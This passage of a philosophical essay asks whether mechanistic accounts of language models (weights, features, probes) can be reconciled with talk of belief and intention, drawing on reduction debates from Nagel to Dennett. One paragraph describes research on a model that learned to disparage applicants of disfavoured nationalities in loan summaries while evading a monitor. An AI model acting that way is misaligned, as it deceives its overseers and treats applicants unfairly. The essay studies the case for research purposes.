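# Whether mechanistic and interpretive descriptions of language models can be reconciled

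## Two descriptions of one language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It is a neural network, so its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. People describe these models in two ways. A mechanistic description explains a model in terms of its architecture, its numbers and the training that set them. An interpretive description explains the model, or its outputs, in terms of meaning, belief, desire, intention or character. Engineers, philosophers and ordinary users switch between the two, often within a sentence, and it isn't obvious that this is justified. Whether the two descriptions can be reconciled is partly a question about neural networks and partly an old question in the philosophy of science.

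A simple example illustrates both descriptions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight chat model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model declined, giving the reason that mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. It would write an advertisement for either substance alone.

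In the mechanistic description, the request entered the network as a string of word-pieces. The network used multiplications and additions to compute a probability for every word-piece that might come next. A program picked "I", added it to the text and ran the computation again to get the next piece of "I apologize". It repeated this until the reply was complete.

In the interpretive description, which is shorter, Claude knew that the mixture is poisonous, did not want to help anyone get hurt, and refused on principle. Anthropic describes its models similarly. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and character that the company wants its Claude models to have. They deliberately use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect a model that learned from human text to reason with human concepts. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems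 With Claude's Constitution*, quotes its line that a model declining a task should be a "transparent conscientious objector", open about not helping even when it keeps its reasons to itself. Anthropic also uses the document in training, so this interpretive description is one cause of the behaviour it describes.

### How the network produces text

The word-pieces, called tokens, are words, fragments of words and special characters. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, so the list at "ammonia" can include information about "bleach". Multi-layer perceptron layers process the information within each position, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the final list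 into probabilities for the next token.

A language model's weights are numbers that determine what each layer does. They are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A request about bleach alone and a request about bleach with ammonia produce different activations even though the weights are the same, which is why most of the search for beliefs and goals inside models focuses on activations.

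The network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure chooses one. It may take the most probable token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with any one sample from it. For example, the claim that Claude refuses a certain kind of request describes the distribution, and a single refusal is only one sample from it.

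Training comes in two stages. In pre-training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust the weights so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The quantity they reduce is the training loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, given the tokens before it. If the model gave the tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss with base-2 logarithms is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, the same as for a uniform guess among four options at each position. If it gave every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The formula has no term for truth, helpfulness or harm.

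Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into a chat assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and they use human preferences between responses as a reward signal. Lin points out that both procedures change the same weights that already hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model. So the same set of weights holds both whatever produces the refusal about bleach and what the model has learned about chemistry. The loss above therefore describes only part of a chat model's training.

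### Looking for parts

All of this describes how any such model works, but it explains almost nothing about why this one refused. Nobody wrote the refusal as a rule. According to Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, models learn their own strategies during training, and these strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word, which even the developers cannot decipher.

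Researchers therefore look for larger parts inside the network. The usual candidate is a feature, a pattern in the activations that they take to represent some property. If one treats the activations at a layer as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature is often a direction in that space. Single neurons are poor candidates because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and that this works because only a few features are active at a time.

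Three tools will come up repeatedly:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for any one input. The hope is that the dictionary entries are the model's features.
- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations, for example whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which leaves open whether the model uses it.
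- Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes.

For the bleach request, Lindsey and colleagues used a 30-million-feature relative of the sparse autoencoder. They worked backwards from the first token of the refusal, "I", to find which features had contributed to it, then removed important ones to see what the model would write instead. Across many harmful requests, they found features for particular dangers that feed into features for harmful requests in general, the latter typically responding in a conversation between a human and an assistant. They suspect that pre-training produces the first group and post-training connects it to the second.

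This is a mechanistic description too, although it contains the phrase "harmful request". Where that phrase came from will matter shortly.

### Interpretation and interpretability

Despite its name, the research field called interpretability mostly produces mechanistic descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues divide the field into building models simple enough to understand from the start, explaining why a model made a particular decision, and explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems. They call the last mechanistic interpretability. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, tie it to what philosophers mean by a mechanism, a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon.

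Someone giving an interpretive description of a model treats its output as meaningful and asks what belief, aim or trait would make sense of it. Researchers do this too. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, cite published work on whether language models "know what they know" and on which moral beliefs they encode. The practice has a philosophical defence in interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces this view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, for whom to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can suitably interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. Researchers can attribute beliefs to models this way without deciding whether interpretationism is true. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in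 Language Models*, inferred beliefs from models' outputs, checked how well those beliefs predicted other outputs, and concluded that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models.

An interpretive description also needs a subject, and "Claude" might name the network or a character whose lines the network writes.

Both descriptions are easily reduced to slogans. The mechanistic one becomes "just autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots", and the interpretive one becomes "proto-agents" or "superhuman reasoners". Lin argues that each slogan presents one real feature of these systems as the whole. The slogans are easy to reject, but three apparent conflicts remain between the more careful versions of the two descriptions.

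### The mechanism seems to leave nothing to explain

Someone with the weights, the request and unlimited time could calculate the probability of every token in the refusal by arithmetic, without asking what the model knew about chloramine. The mechanistic description therefore looks complete. Belief and principle then seem unnecessary, a story people tell because the output resembles human speech.

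Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a mechanistic explanation of a language model refutes an interpretive one only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the mechanistic one is better. They doubt that "it's only matrix multiplication" normally meets even the first condition. Most people accept that a human action can be explained both by neurons and by what the person wanted, and don't think the first explanation refutes the second. Anyone who thinks it does for language models must either also give up the idea that humans have beliefs or explain how the two cases differ.

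If physical events are enough to cause an action, it is hard to see what a belief adds. This is a serious reason to think that the explanations compete, and it applies to brains as much as to networks. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that many philosophers would rather accept that an action has two sufficient causes than deny that wanting something ever makes anyone reach for it. Whether there are two causes, or one cause under two descriptions, depends on how belief relates to mechanism, and philosophers have several models of that relation.

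On the second condition, the mechanistic explanation is usually favored because it is simpler, since it doesn't refer to mental states. But simplicity decides only between explanations that are otherwise equal, and these two differ in what they predict. "Matrix multiplication" fits whatever the model does, including the opposite of what it did. "It knows that the mixture is toxic and won't help with dangerous things" predicts that the model will also refuse to write an advertisement for bleach mixed with acid, and that it will write a warning label for ammonia. Those predictions would be false of a model that merely reacted to the words "bleach" and "ammonia" together, even though it would behave just as Claude did in the original test.

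A complete mechanistic description is also too detailed for a person to follow. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) remark that the only fully faithful explanation of an output is the whole computation that led to it, and that such an explanation is useless. Explanations that people can follow leave things out. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures only a small fraction of what is going on in the model.

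This shows only that describing the mechanism doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs. In some cases, a mechanistic explanation does compete with a mental one. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that training on human reports of conscious experience may fully explain why a model produces such reports, with no experience behind them.

### The vocabularies do not meet

The mechanistic description of a language model is in terms of layers, directions and probabilities, while the interpretive one is in terms of harm, honesty and refusal. Deriving an interpretive claim from mechanistic ones requires a further statement that links the two sets of terms.

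Holtzman and Tan call these two descriptions "abstraction languages". The geometric terms are precise but limited in scope, because a researcher has to define each one fully before using it. Ordinary language has what the two call "productive vagueness", which lets people state a hypothesis before they can make it exact. For example, an instruction to "think step by step" calls up a loose cluster of associations that the model has learned, rather than a particular direction in activation space. Holtzman and Tan insist that claims in either language can be tested and found false.

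Labeling a feature does not by itself reconcile the mechanistic and interpretive descriptions. People label a direction "harmful request" after looking at the texts on which the feature was active and choosing a phrase to sum them up. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers use "feature" both for an internal component, such as a direction, and for the property it is supposed to represent, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Using one word for both hides the need to explain what makes this direction represent harmful requests, rather than requests that resemble those in the training examples.

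Even a correct link between the two descriptions may be complicated. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, is a standard example of how a few simple rules can produce elaborate large-scale patterns. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) contrasts it with beliefs and desires, which are "notoriously complex at the reductive level". A belief could therefore correspond to a pattern spread across much of the network rather than to a single direction.

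### Reasons can be bad, and mechanisms just happen

The mixture's toxic gas is a good reason not to advertise it, while the ugliness of the name "ammonia" would be a bad one. A matrix multiplication can contain an error by somebody's standard, but it cannot itself be justified or unjustified. So the interpretive description seems to involve evaluating something that the mechanistic description can only describe.

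The word "reason" has several senses, and distinguishing them changes how the conflict looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts, and adds that some reasons explain an action without doing either. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If she introduces it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that benefit is her motivating reason, even though the normative reason favours the same action.

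Chloramine's toxicity is a reason not to write the advertisement, no matter who declines to write it, and measuring activations can't change that. Whether it was *Claude's* reason is a different question. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) takes up Davidson's answer for humans, which is that a reason can make an act look sensible without being the reason someone did it, because the reason someone did it must be part of the act's causal explanation. By that standard, mechanisms are relevant to whether toxicity was Claude's reason. The paper also requires that an objective belong to the system itself before we attribute agency to the system. It finds that none of its experiments could establish this, since an objective supplied from outside would explain the behaviour equally well. That test is demanding, because people get most of their principles from other people and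 we still count those principles as theirs. "Belonging to the system" must therefore mean something other than not having come from outside.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that causes of this sort could never be enough, because models select tokens by likelihood, consistency or an external score and never recognise or weigh "reasons as reasons". It adds that written-out reasoning doesn't help, because the same statistical process generates it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies in effect that we ask no more of people. It argues that when we ask for an explanation, we want considerations that would make sense of the answer, and that a person who gives them can't observe their own neurons either.

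The reply seems right about what people usually want when they ask why, but it doesn't show that the reason a model gives is the one that caused its behavior. Claude began its refusal with "I" before it had written anything about gas, so the refusal must have been started by something already present in the activations at that first token, not by the later words. If that was a state that responds to the danger of the mixture, however the mixture is described, and if removing that state removes the refusal, there is a case for calling the danger Claude's reason. If it was a reaction to two words appearing side by side, Claude gave a good reason to refuse, but not the reason it refused.

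## What would count as reconciling two descriptions

Suppose researchers find a pattern in Claude's activations that tracks the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia and causes Claude to refuse to help someone do it. They could claim that the pattern is Claude's belief that the mixture is dangerous, that it plays the role of such a belief, that it only accompanies one, or that finding it makes the word "belief" unnecessary. Each claim needs different evidence. Philosophers worked out most of the requirements long before language models existed, using gases, money and octopuses as examples.

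### Deriving one description from the other

The strictest standard is reduction. Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), defines it as explaining the laws of one field by a theory usually devised for another. His main example is heat. Physicists had stated laws about the temperature of gases without referring to molecules, and in the nineteenth century Maxwell and Boltzmann derived some of these laws from the mechanics of molecules.

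One such law relates the pressure $p$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of a gas with $N$ molecules:

$$pV = NkT$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. Mechanics, with a statistical assumption about the positions and speeds of the molecules, gives a similar equation in which $\bar{E}$ is the average kinetic energy of a molecule:

$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3}N\bar{E}$$

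The second equation doesn't contain temperature, and no amount of further mechanics will put it there. The derivation needs one more premise, which links the two vocabularies:

$$\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$$

With this premise, the gas law follows by substitution. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the average energy is $1.5 \times 1.38\times10^{-23} \times 300$, or about $6.2\times10^{-21}$ joules. Philosophers call the linking premise a bridge law. Nagel's two formal conditions for reduction are that a bridge law exists for every term the lower theory lacks, and that the higher theory's laws then follow logically.

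A reduction of interpretive claims about a language model would need the same ingredients. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, which is an attack on reduction, sets out the pattern that a defender has to complete:

$$S_1 \rightarrow S_2 \qquad P_1 \rightarrow P_2 \qquad S_1 \leftrightarrow P_1 \qquad S_2 \leftrightarrow P_2$$

Let $S_1 \rightarrow S_2$ be the generalization "if the model takes a request to be dangerous, it declines". Bridge laws match $S_1$ to some condition $P_1$ on the activations and $S_2$ to some condition $P_2$ on the output probabilities, and the weights have to guarantee that $P_1$ leads to $P_2$. Even the bridge law for declining, which looks like the easier one, is awkward to state, because "I apologize", "Sorry, but no" and a polite sentence in Portuguese are all ways of declining and may not share a single token.

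Nagel asks what kind of statement a bridge law is, and his discussion applies directly to probes. The link between temperature and molecular energy can't be true by definition, because people used thermometers competently without any idea of molecules. It might be a convention, a decision to use temperature as the measure of an energy that nobody can observe, or it might be a factual hypothesis. Nagel says this depends on whether physicists have another way to determine the energy. If they can calculate it from a gas's viscosity or from how it conducts heat, they can check whether temperature is proportional to it.

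A team might train a probe on sentences labelled true and false and call the resulting direction "what the model believes". This is a convention until the team has a second way to identify the model's beliefs, such as what the model does when something depends on the answer. It then becomes a hypothesis that could be wrong. The team can't avoid that test by redefining "belief" as activity along this direction. Nagel calls the same kind of redefinition of temperature "unwitting double talk", because the sentence one then derives looks like the old law but has a different meaning.

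Nagel doesn't think the formal conditions are enough, since anyone can derive a law from premises chosen for the purpose. If the kinetic theory had yielded only the gas law, he says, few physicists would have been impressed. They valued it because it corrected the gas laws where they were only approximately right, led to new ones, and connected laws that had seemed independent. A reduction of Claude's refusals should likewise improve on the interpretive description, for example by predicting which odd wordings will get Claude to comply with a dangerous request.

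### One state, many mechanisms

The best-known objection to reducing psychology is that different creatures could share a mental state without sharing a mechanism. In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), Putnam considers the claim that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Its defenders have to find one state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses when they are in pain, and that couldn't occur in any creature incapable of pain. Putnam admits that such a state could exist, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately into nearly the same structure. But the theory has to hold for every mental state, so it fails if mammals and octopuses both get hungry and hunger is physically different in the two.

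Fodor generalizes the point with Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some exchanges involve strings of wampum and others involve banknotes or signatures on cheques. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or". Nobody would expect such a list to appear in a law of physics. Fodor concludes that every event that economics describes can be physical without economics reducing to physics. He also notes that computers strengthen the case against reduction, because a machine could fit a psychological description without containing any neurons.

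Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, which a system is in because of how its inputs, outputs and other states are connected, whatever it is made of. The physical state that plays this part in a particular creature is that creature's realization of pain. Putnam described the connections with a table giving the probability of each next state and output for each input. He remarked in passing that everything fits some such table under some description. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find beliefs in a network, because a match that any system could have is not evidence that the network has beliefs.

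He also explains why someone might want to claim identity even though a claim of correlation leads to the same predictions. If light only accompanies electromagnetic radiation, one can still ask what light is and why the two occur together, but neither question remains if light *is* the radiation. Similarly, if we say only that a direction in the activations correlates with the model's belief, we still have to find the belief itself.

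### Whether one trained model is a local case

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts that pain has many realizations and denies that this ends reduction. The bridge law only has to name the kind of system it covers:

$$S \rightarrow (M \leftrightarrow P)$$

If mental state $M$ occurs exactly when physical state $P$ does in systems with structure $S$, then human pain could reduce to human neurology and octopus pain to octopus neurology. Kim calls these local reductions and suspects they are the norm in science.

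One objection is that even members of one species vary too much, because brains differ from person to person and change with age and injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists evidently find people similar enough to study together, and adds that humans are probably less alike than cars of one Chevrolet model. If people differed too much, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's brain, but the research might no longer be worth doing.

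A trained language model suits this proposal better than any species. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku in different data centres have identical weights, so $S$ can be "systems with exactly these weights". Research on a single structure is also worthwhile here, since millions of people may use a model with the same weights.

A bridge law that relies on a direction in one model can't be applied unchanged to the rest of its family. Two networks that start from different random weights will not end up with their neurons in the same order, even if they have the same architecture and training text, so the numbers that specify a direction in one don't have the same meaning in the other. At best, the family shares a recipe, such as "train a probe on these sentences at a middle layer", that finds a suitable direction in each member. Further training of the same model may also break a bridge law, so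 researchers would have to check it again after every update.

Representations can also vary within a single model. Claude might represent the danger one way when the request is in English, another way in Japanese and a third way when the chemicals appear only as formulas. Kim allows for this by letting $P$ be a list of alternatives. Researchers can find out how long the list gets. If three patterns cover every case they can think of, they have a slightly untidy reduction. If each new batch of prompts adds more patterns, Fodor's complaint about money applies even within one network.

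Local reduction gives up a general account. Kim quotes Ned Block's question of what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers by comparing pain to jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. There is no science of jade beyond the sciences of those two, and if pain is similar, there is no unified science of pain. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, also holds that human, ape and robot psychology would have to be separate sciences if psychological terms name states with many realizations. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's inference from many realizations to the end of a unified psychology. The dispute matters a good deal to someone asking whether language models have beliefs, because a local result for Claude wouldn't answer that, but it matters little to someone who needs to know whether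 this model takes this mixture to be toxic.

### Reduction by role

By 1999 Kim had come to think that bridge laws were the wrong tool. A bridge law might state, for example, that pain occurs exactly when certain nerve fibres fire. Kim (1999) points out in *Making Sense of Emergence* that this connection is what we want explained, including why the firing goes with pain rather than an itch, and the law simply assumes it. Such a law is even compatible with dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate, as long as the two are correlated.

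His replacement has three steps, which he illustrates with the gene. The first is to define the thing by its causal role: a gene is whatever passes on characteristics from parents to offspring. The second is to find what fills that role, which turned out to be DNA. The third is to explain how DNA passes on those characteristics. After that, no question remains about why genes and DNA occur together.

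In the bleach case, the first step might be to define "taking the mixture to be toxic" as a state with particular causes and effects. Mentions of the two chemicals, under any of their names, would cause it, and it would cause warnings, correct answers about ventilation and, combined with an aversion to harm, refusals. The second step is to search the activations for a pattern that fits this definition, and the third is to explain how later layers use the pattern to produce those effects. Lindsey and colleagues' tracing of the refusal contributes to the second and third steps. Someone who labels a feature after reading a sample of texts skips the first step.

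The first step is hard because the role mentions an aversion to harm, which is another mental state that needs defining. The philosopher David Lewis proposed defining all the states together, by their relations to one another and to inputs and outputs. A direction then counts as the belief only if other parts of the network play the roles of the desires and other beliefs it works with. Kim observes in a footnote that, on this approach, humans and Martians would share no mental state unless the same complete psychology were true of both. A language model that forgets each conversation and never gets hungry may well not meet that condition. If so, its states could at most resemble human beliefs by filling part of their role.

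Some mental states may not be definable by their functional role. Kim thinks this is true of the felt quality of experience, such as the way pain hurts, but he is more optimistic about states like perceiving and reasoning. So a successful functional reduction of Claude's beliefs would leave open whether Claude feels anything.

### Whether the belief does any work

If belief doesn't reduce to mechanism, the earlier worry returns that it has nothing left to do. Kim turned this worry into an argument, which for the refusal goes as follows:

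1. The weights, the request and the random draw that picks each token are together sufficient to cause the refusal.
2. Claude's belief that the mixture is toxic is distinct from all of these and from the computation they produce.
3. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, apart from coincidences such as two gunmen hitting the same victim at once.
4. Therefore the belief didn't cause the refusal.

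The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls the exclusion argument the leading objection to the view that mental causes are distinct from the physical causes of the same behaviour. The argument's first premise is that physical causes are sufficient for the behaviour. For people, this is an extrapolation from the success of physics, but for a language model we can check it by rerunning the computation. Kim avoids the conclusion by rejecting the second premise, that the mental and physical causes are distinct. If this instance of the belief is identical to this pattern of activations, it has all the pattern's causal powers.

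The exclusion argument may prove too much. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether it would take causal power away from everything above the level of fundamental physics. This matters for interpretability research because a "harmful request" feature is a pattern in many numbers, and those numbers are patterns of electric charge in a chip. The charges are sufficient for whatever the chip does next, so anyone who uses the argument to dismiss Claude's beliefs has to explain why it doesn't also rule out features and neurons.

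Another reply questions what "cause" means in the third premise. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward analyses causes as things one could in principle change to change their effects. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, use the related idea that a cause makes a difference. $F$ causes $G$ only if $G$ occurs when $F$ is present and doesn't occur when $F$ is absent.

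The exact activations that preceded the refusal meet the first condition, because Claude refuses when they occur. If the user had written "household bleach", the activations would have been slightly different and Claude would presumably still have refused, so the exact activations fail the second condition. Claude's belief that the request was dangerous may meet both, because without that belief Claude would have written the advertisement. In that case the belief, rather than the exact activations, makes the difference to whether Claude refuses, which is the reverse of the exclusion argument's conclusion.

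List and Menzies stress that whether the belief or the fine detail makes the difference depends on the facts. If trivial changes of wording turned the refusal on and off, the fine detail would be making the difference, not the supposed belief. The reply therefore makes the philosophical dispute testable. Researchers could vary the activations while the belief stays the same, then vary the belief, and see which changes the refusal.

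There are two objections to calling a belief a cause because it makes a difference. One is that nobody can change the belief while holding the activations fixed, so a clean experiment on the belief alone is impossible. Woodward replies that a fair test shouldn't hold fixed the things that make up the variable under study. That seems right, since doctors who test whether lowering a fever helps don't hold the motion of the patient's molecules fixed. The other objection is that real causation requires producing an effect, not just making a difference to it. This is harder to answer, but people who want to predict or control a model usually need to know what makes a difference, so the weaker notion of cause is enough for their purposes.

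### Norms of rationality and known weights

Donald Davidson gave a different reason against bridge laws. In "Mental Events" (1970), he held that mental events cause physical ones, that causes and effects always fall under strict laws, and that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. To reconcile these claims, he said that each mental event is also a physical event, and that strict laws cover it only when it is described in physical terms. He called this position anomalous monism.

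Davidson based the third claim on how we attribute beliefs. An interpreter looks for a set of beliefs and desires that makes someone largely consistent and sensible, and gives up an earlier attribution when later behaviour makes another set fit better. Measurements of voltage or length don't have to meet this standard of being sensible. Davidson thought no exact law could connect terms from two schemes of description that must meet such different standards.

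A language model looks like a good test of this because everything on the physical side is known. Suppose that Claude refuses the advertisement but, in a short story, has a character mix bleach and ammonia to scrub a bathroom and feel fine afterwards. One interpreter concludes that Claude knows the mixture is toxic and was writing careless fiction. Another concludes that Claude never had the belief, only a habit of refusing certain advertisements. Each can keep that interpretation by adjusting other assumptions. The activations during the story are further evidence, but weighing them still requires a view about what something with that belief would reasonably write. Davidson's argument doesn't depend on missing information, so knowing every weight doesn't answer it.

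Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that calling a model strategically deceptive requires claims about its beliefs and goals, and that for current models the facts may not determine which claims are correct. In one of their cases, developers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or just a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely in such a narrow setting, and would test this by looking at how the behaviour changes in closely related situations.

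Davidson's argument, if it works, excludes an exact general rule linking the two descriptions but leaves room for a good approximate one. It is about strict laws, and as Fodor notes, the laws of psychology and economics nearly always have exceptions. A probe that agrees with careful interpreters 95 times out of 100 is compatible with it. Davidson also did not deny that the physical facts fix the mental ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and for one fixed network one could imagine listing the best interpretation of each. Fodor, borrowing a remark of Davidson's, says of a similar list that only brute enumeration could convince us it was right. Such a list would link the two descriptions completely without explaining anything.

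### Patterns that are worth describing

In "Intentional Systems" (1971), Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one works out its next state from its circuits. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do. From the intentional stance, the only one of much use to an opponent, one assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, and works out its best move.

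That makes the intentional stance convenient, and critics took Dennett to be saying that beliefs are only a convenience. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he replied that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every data point, even if the description gets some points wrong. In the Game of Life, for instance, somebody who talks about moving shapes can predict the grid much faster than somebody who updates every cell, though with occasional errors.

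An invented example shows how this would work for a model. Suppose researchers record whether it refuses each of 1,000 requests, half of which it does refuse. A plain list of the outcomes takes 1,000 bits. The rule "it refuses what it takes to be dangerous" gets 950 of them right. Someone who uses the rule still has to say which 50 are exceptions, and that takes about 282 bits:

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{50} \approx 282$$

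The rule therefore saves about 718 bits, and the pattern is real in Dennett's sense if stating the rule takes fewer bits than that. This count is somewhat misleading, because the rule is short only for a reader who already knows which things are dangerous. But the reader could reuse that knowledge for the next thousand requests and for a thousand other models.

Dennett accepted that two interpreters might attribute different sets of beliefs to a system, make different errors and predict its behavior about equally well overall, with no deeper fact making one of them right. Philosophers who follow Fodor find this unacceptable because they think a belief is a state inside the system with effects of its own. On their view, good predictions are evidence for a belief but can't be all there is to having one. The same record of refusals could therefore satisfy Dennett completely, while they would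 still want evidence from inside the network.

One practical reason for their doubt is that false descriptions can predict well. Navigators steer by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth. We know this is a useful fiction because astronomers have a better account, which also explains why the sphere works for navigation and where it fails. For language models, one candidate for the better account is that a model, like a library or a printing press, passes on other people's meanings without having beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences. They reply that a simple program that swaps one name for another in existing sentences does that too, and its sentences still get their meaning from human authors. They find it harder to explain,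 on this view, how a model can make up a name for something new and go on using it, because no author ever used that name for that thing. They count such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs, for anyone who takes interpretationism seriously.

### Doing without beliefs

In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Paul Churchland took the most radical position: he expected neuroscience to replace the concepts of belief and desire rather than explain them. He treated everyday use of these concepts as a theory, and thought it a poor one because it explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and connects badly with the rest of science. Theories with these faults are usually abandoned, as alchemy was.

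William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon applied the argument to neural networks in "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990). They trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to classify 16 sentences such as "dogs have fur" as true or false. They then trained another on the same sentences plus one more. People ordinarily suppose that beliefs are separate items, that someone can gain or lose them one at a time, and that one belief rather than another can cause an action. The three found nothing in the networks that fit this description. Every weight contributed to every answer, and no identifiable part of the second network represented the extra sentence. They concluded that if human memory works the same way, there are no beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them.

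Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument is conditional, and interpretability research bears on the condition. They found no separate parts in the weights of a tiny network. Lindsey and colleagues changed what a large model wrote by removing individual features from its activations, which is some evidence of the separate parts that the 1990 paper didn't find. But Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already objected to treating activation patterns as beliefs, because activations come and go, while a belief is supposed to last when nobody is thinking about it. Claude presumably doesn't stop knowing about chloramine when the conversation turns to gardening. So anyone who calls an activation pattern a belief also needs to explain what in the weights persists between conversations and brings the pattern back.

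Eliminating the word "belief" would also take away a useful way to predict behavior. A replacement would have to predict behavior as well as talk of beliefs does now and be practical for people to use, which rules out working through all the network's multiplications. Until there is such a replacement, the case for dropping the word depends on what future science will provide, as Churchland's did.

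### Explaining and understanding

In 1894 the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote that we explain nature but understand mental life. A chemist explains an explosion by showing that it follows from general laws, while a historian can understand a letter without any laws, by grasping what its author was trying to say and how that fits into the author's life. On this view, the two descriptions of a model might not need reconciling, because they answer different questions.

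Dilthey's separation of explanation from understanding suits text better than the networks that produce it. He thought understanding rests on the life that reader and writer share. A reader can understand Claude's refusal as English, because English speakers made the language, but that doesn't show that there is a life behind the refusal for the reader to share.

Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922) defines sociology as the attempt to understand social action through interpretation and thereby explain its causes. An observer can see at once that a man is chopping wood, but to understand why, the observer has to know whether he is earning a wage, stocking up for winter or working off anger. All three motives would make sense of the chopping, so it takes evidence to determine which was at work. Weber therefore required an interpretation to pass two tests, adequacy as to meaning and causal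 adequacy. Claude's stated reason for refusing easily passes the first. A mechanistic description can supply evidence for the second, and Weber would have treated the stated reason as a hypothesis until it passed that test too.

### The possible outcomes

Some interpretive terms may be kept and others dropped. The same research that led physicists to tie temperature to molecular energy also led them to abandon caloric, the fluid that heat was supposed to be. Similarly, "takes the mixture to be toxic" might turn out to name a definite state of a model even if "refuses on principle" does not. The table shows what each outcome would mean for one attribution, the belief that the mixture is toxic.

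| Outcome | What it claims | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | In this model the belief is a specified pattern, and its effects follow from the weights | A short list of patterns that occur exactly when the model has the belief, a second way to check for the belief, and new or corrected predictions | The list keeps growing as the prompts vary |
| Realization | Some state of this model plays the role of the belief | A role that researchers state in advance, a state that fills it, and an account of how later layers use that state | Unrelated parts fill different bits of the role, or changing the state has no effect |
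| Coexistence without reduction | Each instance of the belief is some activity in the network, but no general rule links the two | Attributions that predict behaviour and make a difference in experiments, while thorough searches for a general link fail | Someone finds a general link, or the attributions stop predicting |
| Useful fiction | The model behaves roughly as if it had the belief | Good predictions in ordinary cases, and failures elsewhere that a different account explains | The attribution also predicts the unusual cases, and a matching state turns up inside |
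| Elimination | There is no such belief, and people should drop the term | A replacement that predicts at least as well at a usable cost and contains nothing with the belief's role | Dropping the term loses predictions that nothing else supplies |

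## Choosing the level of explanation

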